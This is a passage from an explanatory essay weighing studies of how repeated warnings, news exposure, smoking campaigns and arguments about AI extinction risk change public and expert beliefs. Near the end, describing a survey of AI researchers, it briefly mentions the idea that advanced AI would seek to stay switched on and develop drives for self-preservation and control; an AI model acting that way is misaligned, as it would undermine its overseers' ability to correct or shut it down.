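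Maertens and colleagues showed the petition to other participants only after a delay. The benefit of the inoculation message was 0.74 standard deviations immediately, 0.38 after 8 days and 0.28 after 29 days. Another group that reread the message as a booster after about 8 days had a benefit of 0.48 at day 29.

The boosted group did better, but the difference between one reading and two was not statistically significant. The comparison also favours the booster, because the boosted group had last read the message three weeks earlier and the others four weeks earlier. However, the boosted group's effect of 0.48 after three weeks is higher than the 0.38 that one reading produced after 8 days. The second reading may therefore have added to the effect of the first as well as renewing it, but the estimates are too uncertain to establish this.

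Boosters didn't always help. In another of the experiments, people played a game meant to teach them how fake news works by having them spread it on an imaginary social network. The game had a large immediate effect (0.78), but by day 29 the researchers could not detect a clear effect, even among people who had played a booster version.

The most useful comparison for people who give warnings comes from an experiment with 2,220 participants on short videos about emotionally manipulative posts. Everyone in the inoculated groups saw the same video at first. Nine days later, they saw different boosters:

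| Booster video on day 9 | Benefit on day 29 (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| None (an irrelevant video) | 0.23 |
| The original video again | 0.25 |
| A reminder that misinformation is a threat | 0.26 |
| A reminder of how to spot manipulation | 0.44 |

Repeating the original video or the threat worked hardly better than showing an irrelevant video. Explaining the technique again, without any warning, worked best. Across the experiments, how much people remembered predicted the lasting benefit better than how motivated they felt to resist misinformation. Someone who wants Dilys to resist the podcast about AI hype might therefore do better to remind her why a particular reassurance fails than to tell her again that AI is dangerous. This analogy is loose, because the videos taught people to recognise manipulation and didn't try to persuade them of a danger.

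Maertens and colleagues also suspect that quizzing people about what they learned acts as a booster. If they are right, a panel experiment can make an effect look more durable than it would be for newspaper readers, who aren't quizzed on what they read.

### A month of advertisements

People in these experiments received a message no more than three times, while advertisers and television networks repeat theirs for weeks. In 2019, Matthew Goldberg and colleagues tested a series of climate videos on Republicans in two congressional districts. According to Grist, the researchers chose conservatives with middling views on climate change and showed them the advertisements as often as possible in the test areas. *Tailored messaging increases understanding of climate change* (2021) reports that the campaign ran for one month and the researchers surveyed 1,600 people in the districts before and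 after it.

Among conservatives who saw the advertisements, belief that global warming is happening rose by 7 percentage points, and understanding that humans cause it rose by 10, according to the Christian Science Monitor article *GOP group aims to educate fellow Republicans on climate change*. These are substantial changes on a subject that divides the American parties, and the campaign took place in daily life rather than in a laboratory.

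The result doesn't show how much the repetition contributed, because the researchers didn't randomly vary how often people saw the videos. A survey at the end of a campaign also can't show how much of the effect remains after the advertisements stop. In a passage quoted by The Journalist's Resource, Goldberg and colleagues caution that a change in basic beliefs doesn't always change behaviour or support for policies.

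### A month of CNN

David Broockman and Joshua Kalla followed up with people after the messages stopped. *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (Lempinen, 2022) reports that they recruited 763 regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative American channel. They offered a random 40% of them $15 an hour to watch CNN, a rival channel more critical of Donald Trump in its coverage, for almost four weeks before the 2020 election. The paid viewers watched an average of 5.8 hours a week, or more than 20 hours in total. In *Priority Theme Spotlight*, Picot's interview with the researchers, we learn that viewers had to pass quizzes about the programmes to be paid. They got 12.4 of 15 questions right on average, so they had evidently watched attentively.

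Three days after the payments ended, the paid viewers differed from the control group on many topics that CNN had covered. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*, they were 6 percentage points more likely to believe that other countries had controlled the pandemic better, 6 points less likely to believe that Joe Biden would end police funding, and 7 points more likely to support voting by mail. They also rated Trump about 3 points lower on a warmth scale. Their choice of candidate in the election did not change, and their attitudes to policing, race and climate change hardly moved.

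Twenty hours of CNN had modest effects on Fox viewers compared with eight minutes of argument with a chatbot, which lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 12 to 17 points on a 100-point scale. The measures differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But the chatbot responded to each person's own reasons, while CNN's presenters didn't know that Fox viewers were watching or what concerned them.

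Two months later, most of the viewers had gone back to Fox. News Literacy Matters' *Can changing your media diet change your attitudes* (2022) quotes Broockman and Kalla's finding that the effects had "largely receded". Kalla was more cautious in the Yale article, calling the later data inconclusive but saying that many of the effects appeared to have gone.

The viewers may have forgotten what they saw on CNN, or Fox may have persuaded them back. Broockman and Kalla favour the second explanation, arguing that partisan channels keep renewing their viewers' beliefs, partly by leaving out news that would embarrass their own side. If they are right, the experiment is evidence of how repetition maintains a belief, but the repetition that mattered most was on Fox. Researchers could test the two explanations by paying some viewers to watch neither channel after the month of CNN.

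The same may happen with AI. If Gethin watches an alarming documentary and then goes back to a newspaper whose columnists treat AI risk as a joke, his estimate of the risk may drift down even if he remembers the documentary perfectly.

| Messages | Exposures and duration | Effect soon afterwards | Later follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate science articles (Nyhan and colleagues) | One to three, in separate survey waves | More accurate beliefs, more support for action | Largely gone in later waves |
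| COVID-19 fact-checks (Olson) | None, one or two sets, a month or more apart | Belief in false claims fell by about 0.2 points on a 1–4 scale | No detectable effect at the next survey |
| Climate inoculation message (Maertens and colleagues) | One, or two about 8 days apart | Benefit of 0.74 standard deviations | At 29 days, 0.28 after one and 0.48 after two |
| Climate advertisements (The Christian Science Monitor) | As many as possible in a month | Beliefs rose by 7 to 10 percentage points | No later result reported |
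| CNN for Fox viewers (Lempinen) | More than 20 hours in almost four weeks | Gaps of 6 to 7 percentage points on several questions | Mostly gone after two months |

None of these studies shows that the effect grows with each exposure. The fact-check studies come closest to ruling this out for two exposures, while the inoculation studies offer weak evidence of a small cumulative benefit. Both tested far fewer exposures than the hundreds that a public receives over several years.

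Even a lasting change of belief may not lead to action. *Science Misinformation*, Porter's slides from a talk on false beliefs about science, describes an experiment in ten countries that tested corrections of false claims about COVID-19 vaccines. The corrections had no detectable effect on people's attitudes to vaccines or on whether they got vaccinated.

### Smoking and lung cancer

Polls about smoking in the United States cover a much longer period than any experiment. In 1950, researchers in Britain and America reported that people with lung cancer were far more likely to be smokers than other patients. In December 1952, *Reader's Digest*, a magazine with millions of subscribers, ran an article called "Cancer by the Carton". A year later, newspapers reported that painting tobacco tar on the skin of mice had given them tumours.

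Gallup polls found that by 1954, about nine in ten Americans had heard that smoking might cause lung cancer, but only 41% believed that it was one of the causes.

The tobacco companies disputed the link between smoking and lung cancer for decades. In January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, claiming there was no proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer and promising to pay for research. In a 1969 memo about the strategy, the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote, "Doubt is our product." The companies' advertisements resembled the sceptical opinion pieces in Nyhan and colleagues' experiment, except that the public kept seeing them for a generation.

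Belief rose to about 50% in 1957, the year the Surgeon General, the US government's leading spokesman on public health, officially said that smoking was a cause of lung cancer. It was about 45% in 1958 and 50% again in 1960. Chance differences between samples could easily produce a dip of that size, so it may not mean that belief faded after a burst of news.

On 11 January 1964 a later Surgeon General, Luther Terry, released a report concluding that smoking causes lung cancer in men. A committee of ten scientists had reviewed more than 7,000 articles. Terry's office had let the tobacco industry strike candidates for the committee and had excluded anyone who had taken a public position on the question. Several of the members were smokers. The report contained little new research, but it made it harder for a sceptical smoker to say that the scientists had been against cigarettes from the start.

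The share of Americans who believed that smoking caused cancer rose from 44% in 1958 to 78% in 1968. People often quote these two polls to show what the report achieved, but polls ten years apart can't show a sudden jump. The figures also fit poorly with Gallup's 1969 result, when only about 70% believed that smoking caused lung cancer, so differences in wording may account for some of the rise.

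On that question, belief rose about 20 points between 1960 and 1969, or just over 2 points a year. It rose about 1.5 points a year in the six years before, and a little over 1 point a year in the eight years after, reaching about 80% in 1977. If belief had risen at 1 to 1.5 points a year through the 1960s, it would have gained 9 to 14 points. Something unusual about the decade might explain the remaining 6 to 11 points.

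The report could have produced that rise within a week. The rise could also have come from the warnings on cigarette packets, which began in 1966, or from the anti-smoking advertisements that broadcasters had to carry from 1967. The polls fit either a moderate jump during a slow climb or a climb that sped up. They don't fit well with the idea that one authoritative report settled the matter, since about three in ten Americans still weren't convinced five years later. Belief passed 90% only in the 1990s, about four decades after the first widely publicised studies.

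Unlike the effects in the panel experiments, this change of mind lasted. Americans had constant reminders, such as packet warnings and new Surgeon General's reports. They also got new evidence rather than the same article again, as researchers kept tracking deaths among smokers and many people watched a relative who smoked fall ill. The AI warnings Gethin hears have no equivalent figures behind them, because there are no past human extinctions to count, so repeating them for forty years might not have the same result.

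Smoking changed less steadily than belief. Cigarette consumption per adult fell by a few per cent in 1964 and then partly recovered. It fell again in the late 1960s, while the anti-smoking advertisements were airing. In 1971 a ban removed cigarette commercials from television and radio, and most of the anti-smoking advertisements disappeared too, because broadcasters no longer had cigarette commercials to balance. Consumption rose slightly over the next two years, even though belief that smoking causes lung cancer was higher at the end of the 1970s than at the start. Other things changed in those years too, but the pattern suggests that people can keep believing a warning after the reminders stop but become less likely to act on it.

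## What happens when people are given the arguments for AI risk?

Tests of arguments about AI risk are newer and smaller than the polls that followed Americans' beliefs about smoking for decades, and many of the people who run them hope the arguments will work. In one test, the arguments raised the average estimate of the chance of catastrophe by about 1 percentage point. In another, 79% of readers said they had become more concerned. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers asked different questions and only some used a control group.

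### A few sentences of argument

In 2024 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, polled about 570 Americans in four rounds. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, would cause human extinction or leave humans substantially disempowered. They then read one of eleven short texts, rated how compelling it was and gave their estimate again. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* sets out the arguments, one of which is that humans dominate other animals because of their superior abilities, so an AI "species" with abilities superior to ours would dominate us.

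In the largest round, of 500 participants, 65% gave the same estimate both times. Only slightly more people raised their estimate (20%) than lowered it (15%). If people had been equally likely to do either, chance would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in 15. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

People also gave substantially lower estimates when they had to choose a range by pressing a button, perhaps because the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers look normal. Overall, the average starting estimate was 24% and the median was 11%. People whose answers depend on the response format probably had no firm figure in mind, so a change of one or two percentage points is weak evidence that their beliefs changed.

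In the first round, each argument came with counterarguments underneath. Readers of the argument about a second species, for instance, could see the reply that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but haven't obviously dominated them. Of 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. Chance would produce a split that uneven only about one time in 80. AI Impacts then removed the counterarguments, and estimates rose overall in the second and fourth rounds. Different people took part in each round, so something other than the counterarguments could explain the reversal, but it is consistent with the climate experiment in which sceptical articles undid the effect of accurate ones.

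The counterarguments also went unanswered. At the Harvard book event, the moderator raised objections too, but Soares could answer them, and the audience's estimates rose. A reader of the AI Impacts results suggested adding a reply to each counterargument. Researchers could test whether replies make a difference by randomly assigning people to read an argument alone, with an objection, or with an objection and a reply.

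The eleventh text was a control. AI Impacts introduced it, like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It ranked third from the bottom at raising estimates, but readers rated it the third most compelling. People may have been responding partly to the introduction, or to being asked the same question twice. Only about 45 people read each text, so chance could have strongly affected the rankings. But if readers can find a paragraph about music compelling as an argument that AI threatens humanity, researchers can't attribute the whole 1.3-point rise to the real arguments.

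### When expert opinion is reassuring

The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates, although people who warn about AI use it constantly. According to a reader's comment on the results, the text of this argument said that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on human extinction. The reader suggested that people who had given higher figures moved towards the experts' figure. At least half the participants had started at about 11% or higher, so 5% would have been below their own estimates.

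Suppose people take a weighted average of their own estimate and the experts':

new estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × experts' estimate

Here w is the weight they give the experts, from 0 (ignore them) to 1 (adopt their figure). Dilys is at 10% after her radio interview. If she gives the experts a weight of 0.3, a figure of 5% lowers her estimate to 8.5%. Her newest employee, who starts at 1%, goes up to 2.2% after hearing the same thing. If everyone in a group uses the same weight, the average changes by:

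average change = w × (experts' estimate − group's average estimate)

The average is 24% and the expert figure is 5%, so giving the expert figure any weight above zero lowers the average. A weight of 0.1 would lower it by 1.9 points.

Dilys's response is reasonable, because she thinks the experts know more than she does and they are less worried than she is. The campaigner who quotes the 5% figure to alarm her has misjudged what she already believed. She might still care more about AI afterwards, because hearing that people who build the technology put the chance of extinction at 5% may bother her more than her own guess of 10%. AI Impacts asked about probability, so its poll could not detect a change in how much people care.

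Nobody has shown that this explains the poor result. A test would randomly assign people to hear that experts say 5%, that experts say 20%, or no number. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement from 2023 contains no number, so it can't lower anyone's estimate in this way.

### Longer messages

Articles and videos seem to have more effect than a few sentences. The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to inform the public about threats to human survival, showed news articles or videos about AI to 500 American and Dutch adults, in ten surveys of 50 people each. Their average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. The videos raised estimates by nearly 5 percentage points more than the articles did.

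The Observatory also asked people to rank events that could cause human extinction. It counted a message as effective if a person ranked AI higher afterwards or mentioned it for the first time. On average, 40% of people met this standard, ranging from 26% to 64% depending on the message. But the Observatory grouped people who ranked AI lower with those who didn't change its rank. Careless answers can therefore add to the successes but can't offset them. If AI Impacts had used this rule for its estimates, it would have reported that 20% of people became more aware, without showing that 15% became less aware.

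At Harvard, the average estimate rose by 6.4 points, about as much as in the Observatory's surveys. Kestin and Soares also broke the result down by how much people had heard about the subject before. (One person, who had heard nothing, is missing from the table.)

| Heard about the arguments before | People | Estimate went up | Estimate went down | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
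| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The pattern resembles diminishing returns, but the fall among experts depends on only two people. Participants chose from seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares used each range's midpoint, so moving to the next range could count as a change of up to 20 points. Two experts each moving down one range would be enough to lower the average by 4 points.

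The groups began with similar estimates, but afterwards the people more familiar with AI risk had lower estimates than the newcomers. Diminishing returns alone don't explain this, because earlier exposures should already have raised the more familiar people's estimates. Those exposures may have worn off, or people may have heard as many reassurances as warnings. Selection is another possibility. Someone who has read about AI risk for years and still puts it at 50% may be hard to move because they have thought it through, while a reader more easily alarmed by the arguments might have started at 90%.

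Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the event. Someone who arrived thinking he knew the subject might have realised by the end that he had known only a little. If people who changed their minds were more likely to say they had known little, some of the newcomers' larger gains would result from when the question was asked. There was no later survey, so nobody knows whether those gains lasted.

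Of the 35 people who changed their answers, 29 went up and 6 went down. The paper reports a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for this overall rise. The ratio compares a 29 in 35 chance of going up, which fits the data best, with an equal chance of going either way. It is good evidence that the rise wasn't luck, but it doesn't help to tell whether Soares persuaded people or they went up to be polite to him, because both would produce the same split.

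Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had less at stake in whether a warning worked. American and South Korean public research funds paid for their study, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, which mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms (a program that "thinks", for example) affects readers. Such language made little difference to the 718 people who read neutral articles about AI. Another 97 people, the "Doomsday" group, read extracts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major harms so that the researchers could check whether a single reading could change anyone's mind.

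In Hou and colleagues' study, the Doomsday group, who read articles about AI catastrophe, came to see AI's effect on society less favourably and had less confidence that safety tests could prevent harm. The evidence was inconclusive on whether they became more worried about humans losing control of AI. The questions about testing and loss of control were worded differently before and after the reading, so the wording may account for some of the change, or lack of it. The question about society stayed the same, and the evidence for a change there was very strong, but the study measured that change within the Doomsday group and did not compare it with the people who read neutral articles.

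### Adding a control group

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the largest of these studies, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 10,800 people in the United States and Britain for three experiments in 2024. Some participants saw five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups saw five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about AI's benefits. A control group saw none.

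The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause such disasters by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or about 7% and 6% of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the rise was 0.31 points, about 3% of the range, and was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The effect is therefore small but probably real. It is less clear what the ratings measure, because the question asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Someone who thinks AI could wipe out humanity but almost certainly won't might give either a high or a low answer.

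Hoes and Gilardi tested a common criticism of the 2023 extinction statement, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. They found no consistent sign of this. In the first experiment, the headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points. In the second, they seemed to make immediate harms look less serious, but that result did not recur in the third. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

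*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* summarises the results of Johanna Roniger's master's dissertation at Oxford, which received funding from Lightspeed Grants. To compare emotional tones, Roniger randomly divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read an article about how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, through misuse or by getting out of control. One article focused on the dangers, one emphasised promising ways to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

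The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Among its readers, 9% gave existential risk from AI the highest rating on a seven-point scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The share giving the lowest rating was a third of that in the control group. The frightening article also increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most. All three articles increased support for having a federal agency regulate AI. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences among the three were small enough to be due to chance.

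Roniger found that readers thought the frightening article was less credible, which partly offset the fear it caused. The hopeful article seems to have gained support for regulation by persuading people that regulation would work. These explanations are less certain than the differences from the control group, because Roniger controlled which article each person read but not how frightened or convinced they felt. Each tone also had only one article, so something other than tone could explain an article's effect. Roniger warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

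Dilys might respond in the same way. After reading a frightening article, she could raise her estimate of the risk and decide that nothing can be done, while a hopeful one might persuade her that a regulator is worth having without changing her estimate.

People who work on AI may be harder to persuade. Field (2025) tested this on AI researchers and engineers in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, with funding from a Cambridge fellowship for AI safety research. Each participant read one of four texts, assigned at random. One was by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, and another was a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The third was an older warning by Bill Joy, mostly about dangerous technologies other than AI. The fourth, the control, was a magazine article about preventing the misuse of AI that did not mention extinction.

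Before and after reading, participants rated statements such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated." Their answers moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the four texts had similar effects. Field takes this as a sign that experts have robust worldviews that a short text doesn't shift. That may be right, but the experiment is weak evidence that the warnings did nothing, because only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, and with so few it could reliably have detected only a large difference between texts.

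### Which message?

Several of these researchers looked for the best argument, and their rankings differ. In the AI Impacts poll, estimates rose most after arguments about familiar human problems getting out of control. One was that AI could give some people the power to create a future others would consider catastrophic, and another was that it could speed up the invention of other dangerous technologies. Arguments about AI systems as dangerous new agents did less well.

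In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson compared four short texts, and readers gave the highest ratings to a story in which humans gradually lose control of AI. An account of how worried experts are came second, although expert opinion had come last in the AI Impacts poll. Wilson asked readers whether they were more concerned and did not ask for a probability, so they had no estimate to lower. But only 25 people read each text, and the differences in ratings could easily be due to chance.

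A story can also give a sceptical reader something specific to dispute. *The As-If Machine*, the experiment on science funding, reports that the detail of a 14-month wait for a specialist helped participants imagine the effect of the cuts but also gave them a claim to reject. One of Field's participants dismissed a reading as "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Readers rated Russell's sober summary the most plausible of Field's texts.

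The Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI, looked for messages that would lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative. Trippenbach and colleagues ranked message themes for the foundation in October 2025. Messages about jobs came first, and messages about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall and was last or second to last in most demographic groups, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth.

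Each theme had only three messages, so one bad line could substantially lower its score. The mental health theme scored poorly largely because of one line, in which a speaker says that AI "was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without that line, its score rises to average. The existential risk theme might also have scored higher with other messages.

Trippenbach and colleagues say extinction messages fail because people have no comparable experience, are reluctant to think about their own death, and tend to underestimate exponential growth. These explanations are plausible, but the survey tested only which messages people preferred, not why they preferred them. Roniger's results also suggest that calling messages about existential risk ineffective goes too far, since articles about it increased support for regulation compared with a control group.

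The larger disagreement is about what to mobilise people for. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that anger about jobs and children would push AI up the political agenda and create demand for laws that also reduce the more extreme risks. They did not test whether it would. A voter who writes to her member of parliament because her nephew may lose his job to a chatbot might be satisfied with a retraining grant, which would bring a law limiting the most powerful AI systems no closer. But a politician who receives a thousand letters about AI and jobs may be more willing to listen when somebody raises the risk of extinction.

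### Why people reject the extinction statement

Another way to find a better argument is to ask people what is wrong with the existing one. Agreement with the Center for AI Safety's sentence varies widely between groups. Kestin and Soares cite a 2023 poll in which 70% of American voters agreed, and a 2024 survey in which only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did. In another survey, researchers asked Americans to explain their answers. They sorted the comments from the roughly 31% who disagreed into themes, and a comment could fall under more than one.

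| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| Humans will stay in control of AI | 9% |
| AI brings benefits | 9% |
| AI isn't capable of it, for example because it has no feelings | 5% |
| The idea is science fiction | 3% |
| AI has no body | under 1% (two people) |

The most common objection is to how the sentence compares AI with other risks, so arguing about the probability of extinction doesn't address it. The sentence puts AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and many people rejected this or said that climate change was more urgent. Younger people were more likely to give this reason (43%, compared with 28% of older people). Some of the people who gave it may still want governments to reduce the risk from AI.

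People who said "not yet" often seemed to think this settled the matter. They may have assumed there will be time to act later, a separate claim that campaigners could dispute. Some who trusted in human control thought a computer can do only what someone has programmed it to do. This is false of current AI systems, and researchers could test whether correcting the error changes anyone's view of the risk. Hardly anybody objected that AI has no body, so campaigners will rarely need an answer to that objection.

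People don't always know why they believe things, and they may invent a respectable reason when asked for one in a survey. Someone who finds the idea of extinction by computer ridiculous might write about climate change instead. Answering the stated objection wouldn't change their mind, and they would probably produce another.

The researchers who tested arguments about AI risk gave everyone in a group the same text, regardless of their objections. The chatbot that argued with believers in conspiracy theories first asked for their reasons. A similar experiment on AI risk could randomly give half the participants an answer to their own objection and the other half an equally good answer to someone else's. If both kinds of answer worked equally well, the objections people stated probably weren't what kept them from agreeing.

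### Why self-reported changes look larger

Wilson's pilot produced the most impressive figures. Wilson, who hopes to build a mass movement for AI safety, recruited 20 friends and relatives and paid $125.71 for another 80 people from an online panel. They spent an average of three minutes on the whole survey. Afterwards, 79% said the text had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 81% said it had made them more supportive of regulation.

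The question had one answer for people who had become less concerned, one for no change and three for people who had become slightly, moderately or much more concerned. If everyone had picked an answer at random, about 60% would have reported more concern. Wilson scored the answers from −1 to 3, so random picking would also have given an average of 1. The actual average was 1.5. Wilson's readers probably weren't picking at random, but a reader who wanted to be agreeable could choose any of the three answers that reported more concern.

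The question is also hard to answer accurately. A reader has to remember how concerned they were three minutes ago, compare that with how they feel now and decide whether the text caused the difference. It is easier to judge whether the text was worrying and answer that instead. Someone who was already very worried might tick "much more concerned" to endorse the text, even though their concern hadn't changed.

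Reporting the share of people who changed their views can also make an effect look larger than reporting the average change. If 79 out of 100 readers each raise their estimate by 2 points and the rest don't change, the average rises by only 1.6 points, which is close to the AI Impacts result. This can't be the whole explanation, because only 20% of the people in the main AI Impacts poll raised their estimates at all. Some of Wilson's readers may also have become more concerned about a catastrophe without thinking it more likely.

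Before-and-after surveys don't rely on people remembering their earlier views, because researchers record the first answer. But people may still change their answers to please the researchers. A control group that reads nothing doesn't fully solve this problem, because the desire to please may affect only the people who got the message.

| Study and who ran or funded it | People | Message | Comparison | Result |
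|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson (the author) | 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and family | One of four short texts | Readers' own account of the change | 79% said they were more concerned |
| Existential Risk Observatory (the organisation itself) | 500 Americans and Dutch people | News articles and videos | Before and after | Average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3% |
| Kestin and Soares (Harvard event) | 89 attendees | Talk, conversation and questions | Before and after | Average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9% |
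| Hou and colleagues (public research funds) | 97 Americans in the Doomsday group | Extracts from three articles | Before and after | Dimmer view of AI's effect on society, unclear on loss of control |
| AI Impacts (the organisation itself) | 500 Americans in the main round | One short argument | Before and after, plus a text about music | Average estimate rose by about 1.3 points |
| Roniger (Lightspeed Grants) | 1,200 Americans | A frightening, hopeful or mixed article | Random control group | Highest risk rating from 9% after the frightening article, 2% in the control group |
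| Hoes and Gilardi (University of Zurich) | 10,800 Americans and Britons | Five headlines | Random control group that saw none | Up 0.25 to 0.28 points on a five-point scale |
| Field (ERA fellowship) | 87 AI researchers and engineers | One of three warnings | Random group with a neutral article | No significant change |
| Trippenbach and colleagues (Seismic Foundation) | 1,063 Americans | 18 short messages | Messages against one another | Jobs first, existential risk last |

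The results get smaller as the comparisons get stricter, but the studies also differ in their texts and audiences. A cleaner test would also ask a control group Wilson's question. If 50% of people said they were more concerned about AI after reading about an unrelated topic, researchers could subtract that 50% from the 79%.

Bayes' rule gives a rough way to compare the three studies in which people gave probabilities. If each average were one person's estimate, the Observatory's articles and videos would have multiplied that person's odds by about 1.6, the Harvard event by 1.3 and a short AI Impacts argument by 1.07. Gethin's ratio of 1.5 for the researcher on the radio is within this range.

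These ratios show how many exposures people need only if the whole change in each study was real, none of it fades and the tenth message works as well as the first. On those assumptions, someone who starts at 5% would reach 50% after about six exposures with a ratio of 1.6, or about 42 with a ratio of 1.07. Experiments on other subjects give good reasons to doubt the second and third assumptions, and none of these studies of AI risk followed people for long enough, or varied the number of messages enough, to check them. Trippenbach and colleagues came closest to testing repetition. Each person answered 15 questions with four messages in each, and so saw a typical message about three times, but the researchers didn't ask whether anyone believed it more by the end.

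## Why do some well-informed people stay unconvinced?

The people in these experiments spent a few minutes, or an evening at most, on arguments about AI risk. But people who have worked on AI for years still disagree widely about the risk, which suggests that doubters don't just need more exposure to the arguments. Field cites Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who puts it below 1%. Field also cites a survey of thousands of AI researchers, in which roughly 40% gave catastrophic outcomes more than a 10% chance.

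Experts can also mean different things by catastrophe. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years from 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. According to *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a summary of the same survey, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses would count as catastrophic. A costly series of cyber-attacks could meet that standard without killing anyone, so these figures aren't comparable to estimates of extinction risk.

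### Do the doubters know the arguments?

Field e-mailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. About 10% (111 people) responded. Two-thirds of them were academics, a sixth worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety. They rated how well they knew four terms from AI safety research and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

One of the terms was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. People who knew less about such ideas tended to be less concerned. Another term was scalable oversight, or ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among people familiar with it, 15% agreed that we can always just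 turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it.

However, familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated only weakly (−0.23) with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, accounting for about 5% of the variation in that belief. About ten safety researchers could have produced much of the pattern. They knew the terms from their work and mostly disagreed that the risks are overstated. Their agreement averaged 1.57 out of 5, compared with 3.27 among academics. Most of these safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

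People can also know an idea without knowing its name. About half the sample agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, although most of them didn't know the term for this. The most concerned people knew slightly less about machine learning. The claim that fear of AI comes from not knowing how it works is no better supported than the opposite claim, though a sceptic could cite this result for it.

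Suppose Nia has read a lot about AI safety and is worried, while Gethin has read little and isn't. The reading may have persuaded her, or she may have already been worried and looked for books on the subject. Or both may have started the same book, and Gethin stopped after two chapters because he found the argument weak. In all three cases, a survey would show that the person who knows more is more concerned.

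If somebody paid Gethin to finish the book, the result would depend on which explanation is right. If reading the book persuaded Nia, it might persuade him too. If she read it because she was already worried, it may not change his mind, and if he stopped because the argument seemed weak, another ten chapters might irritate him. Field's randomised reading test found no clear effect, but the texts were short and the groups small. The ten people at Harvard who called themselves experts don't help decide between the explanations either, because they too had chosen how much to read.

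### Eighty hours of argument

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that studies prediction, ran a tournament on threats to humanity. According to Hadshar, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters took part. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of predicting events, mostly political ones within a year or two. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two groups argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and that neither persuaded the other much.

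Some readers objected that the superforecasters hadn't engaged with the arguments for long enough, or hadn't heard them from the right people. The Institute responded with a smaller project in April and May 2023, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The eleven concerned participants came from AI safety and related research, many on the recommendation of staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

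The organisers asked the sceptics to read a long series of essays on why this century might be decisive for humanity. Most sceptics also attended question sessions with AI risk experts, including one from Google DeepMind. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The rest of the debate took place on an online forum. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

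The estimates were for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median rose slightly while their average fell, so they didn't move in any clear direction. If we treat the median as one person's estimate, its change implies a likelihood ratio of 1.2 for the whole 80 hours. Gethin assigned a ratio of 1.5 to a single radio interview. A sceptic would need about 14 independent warnings as strong as that interview to go from 0.1% to nearly 25%.

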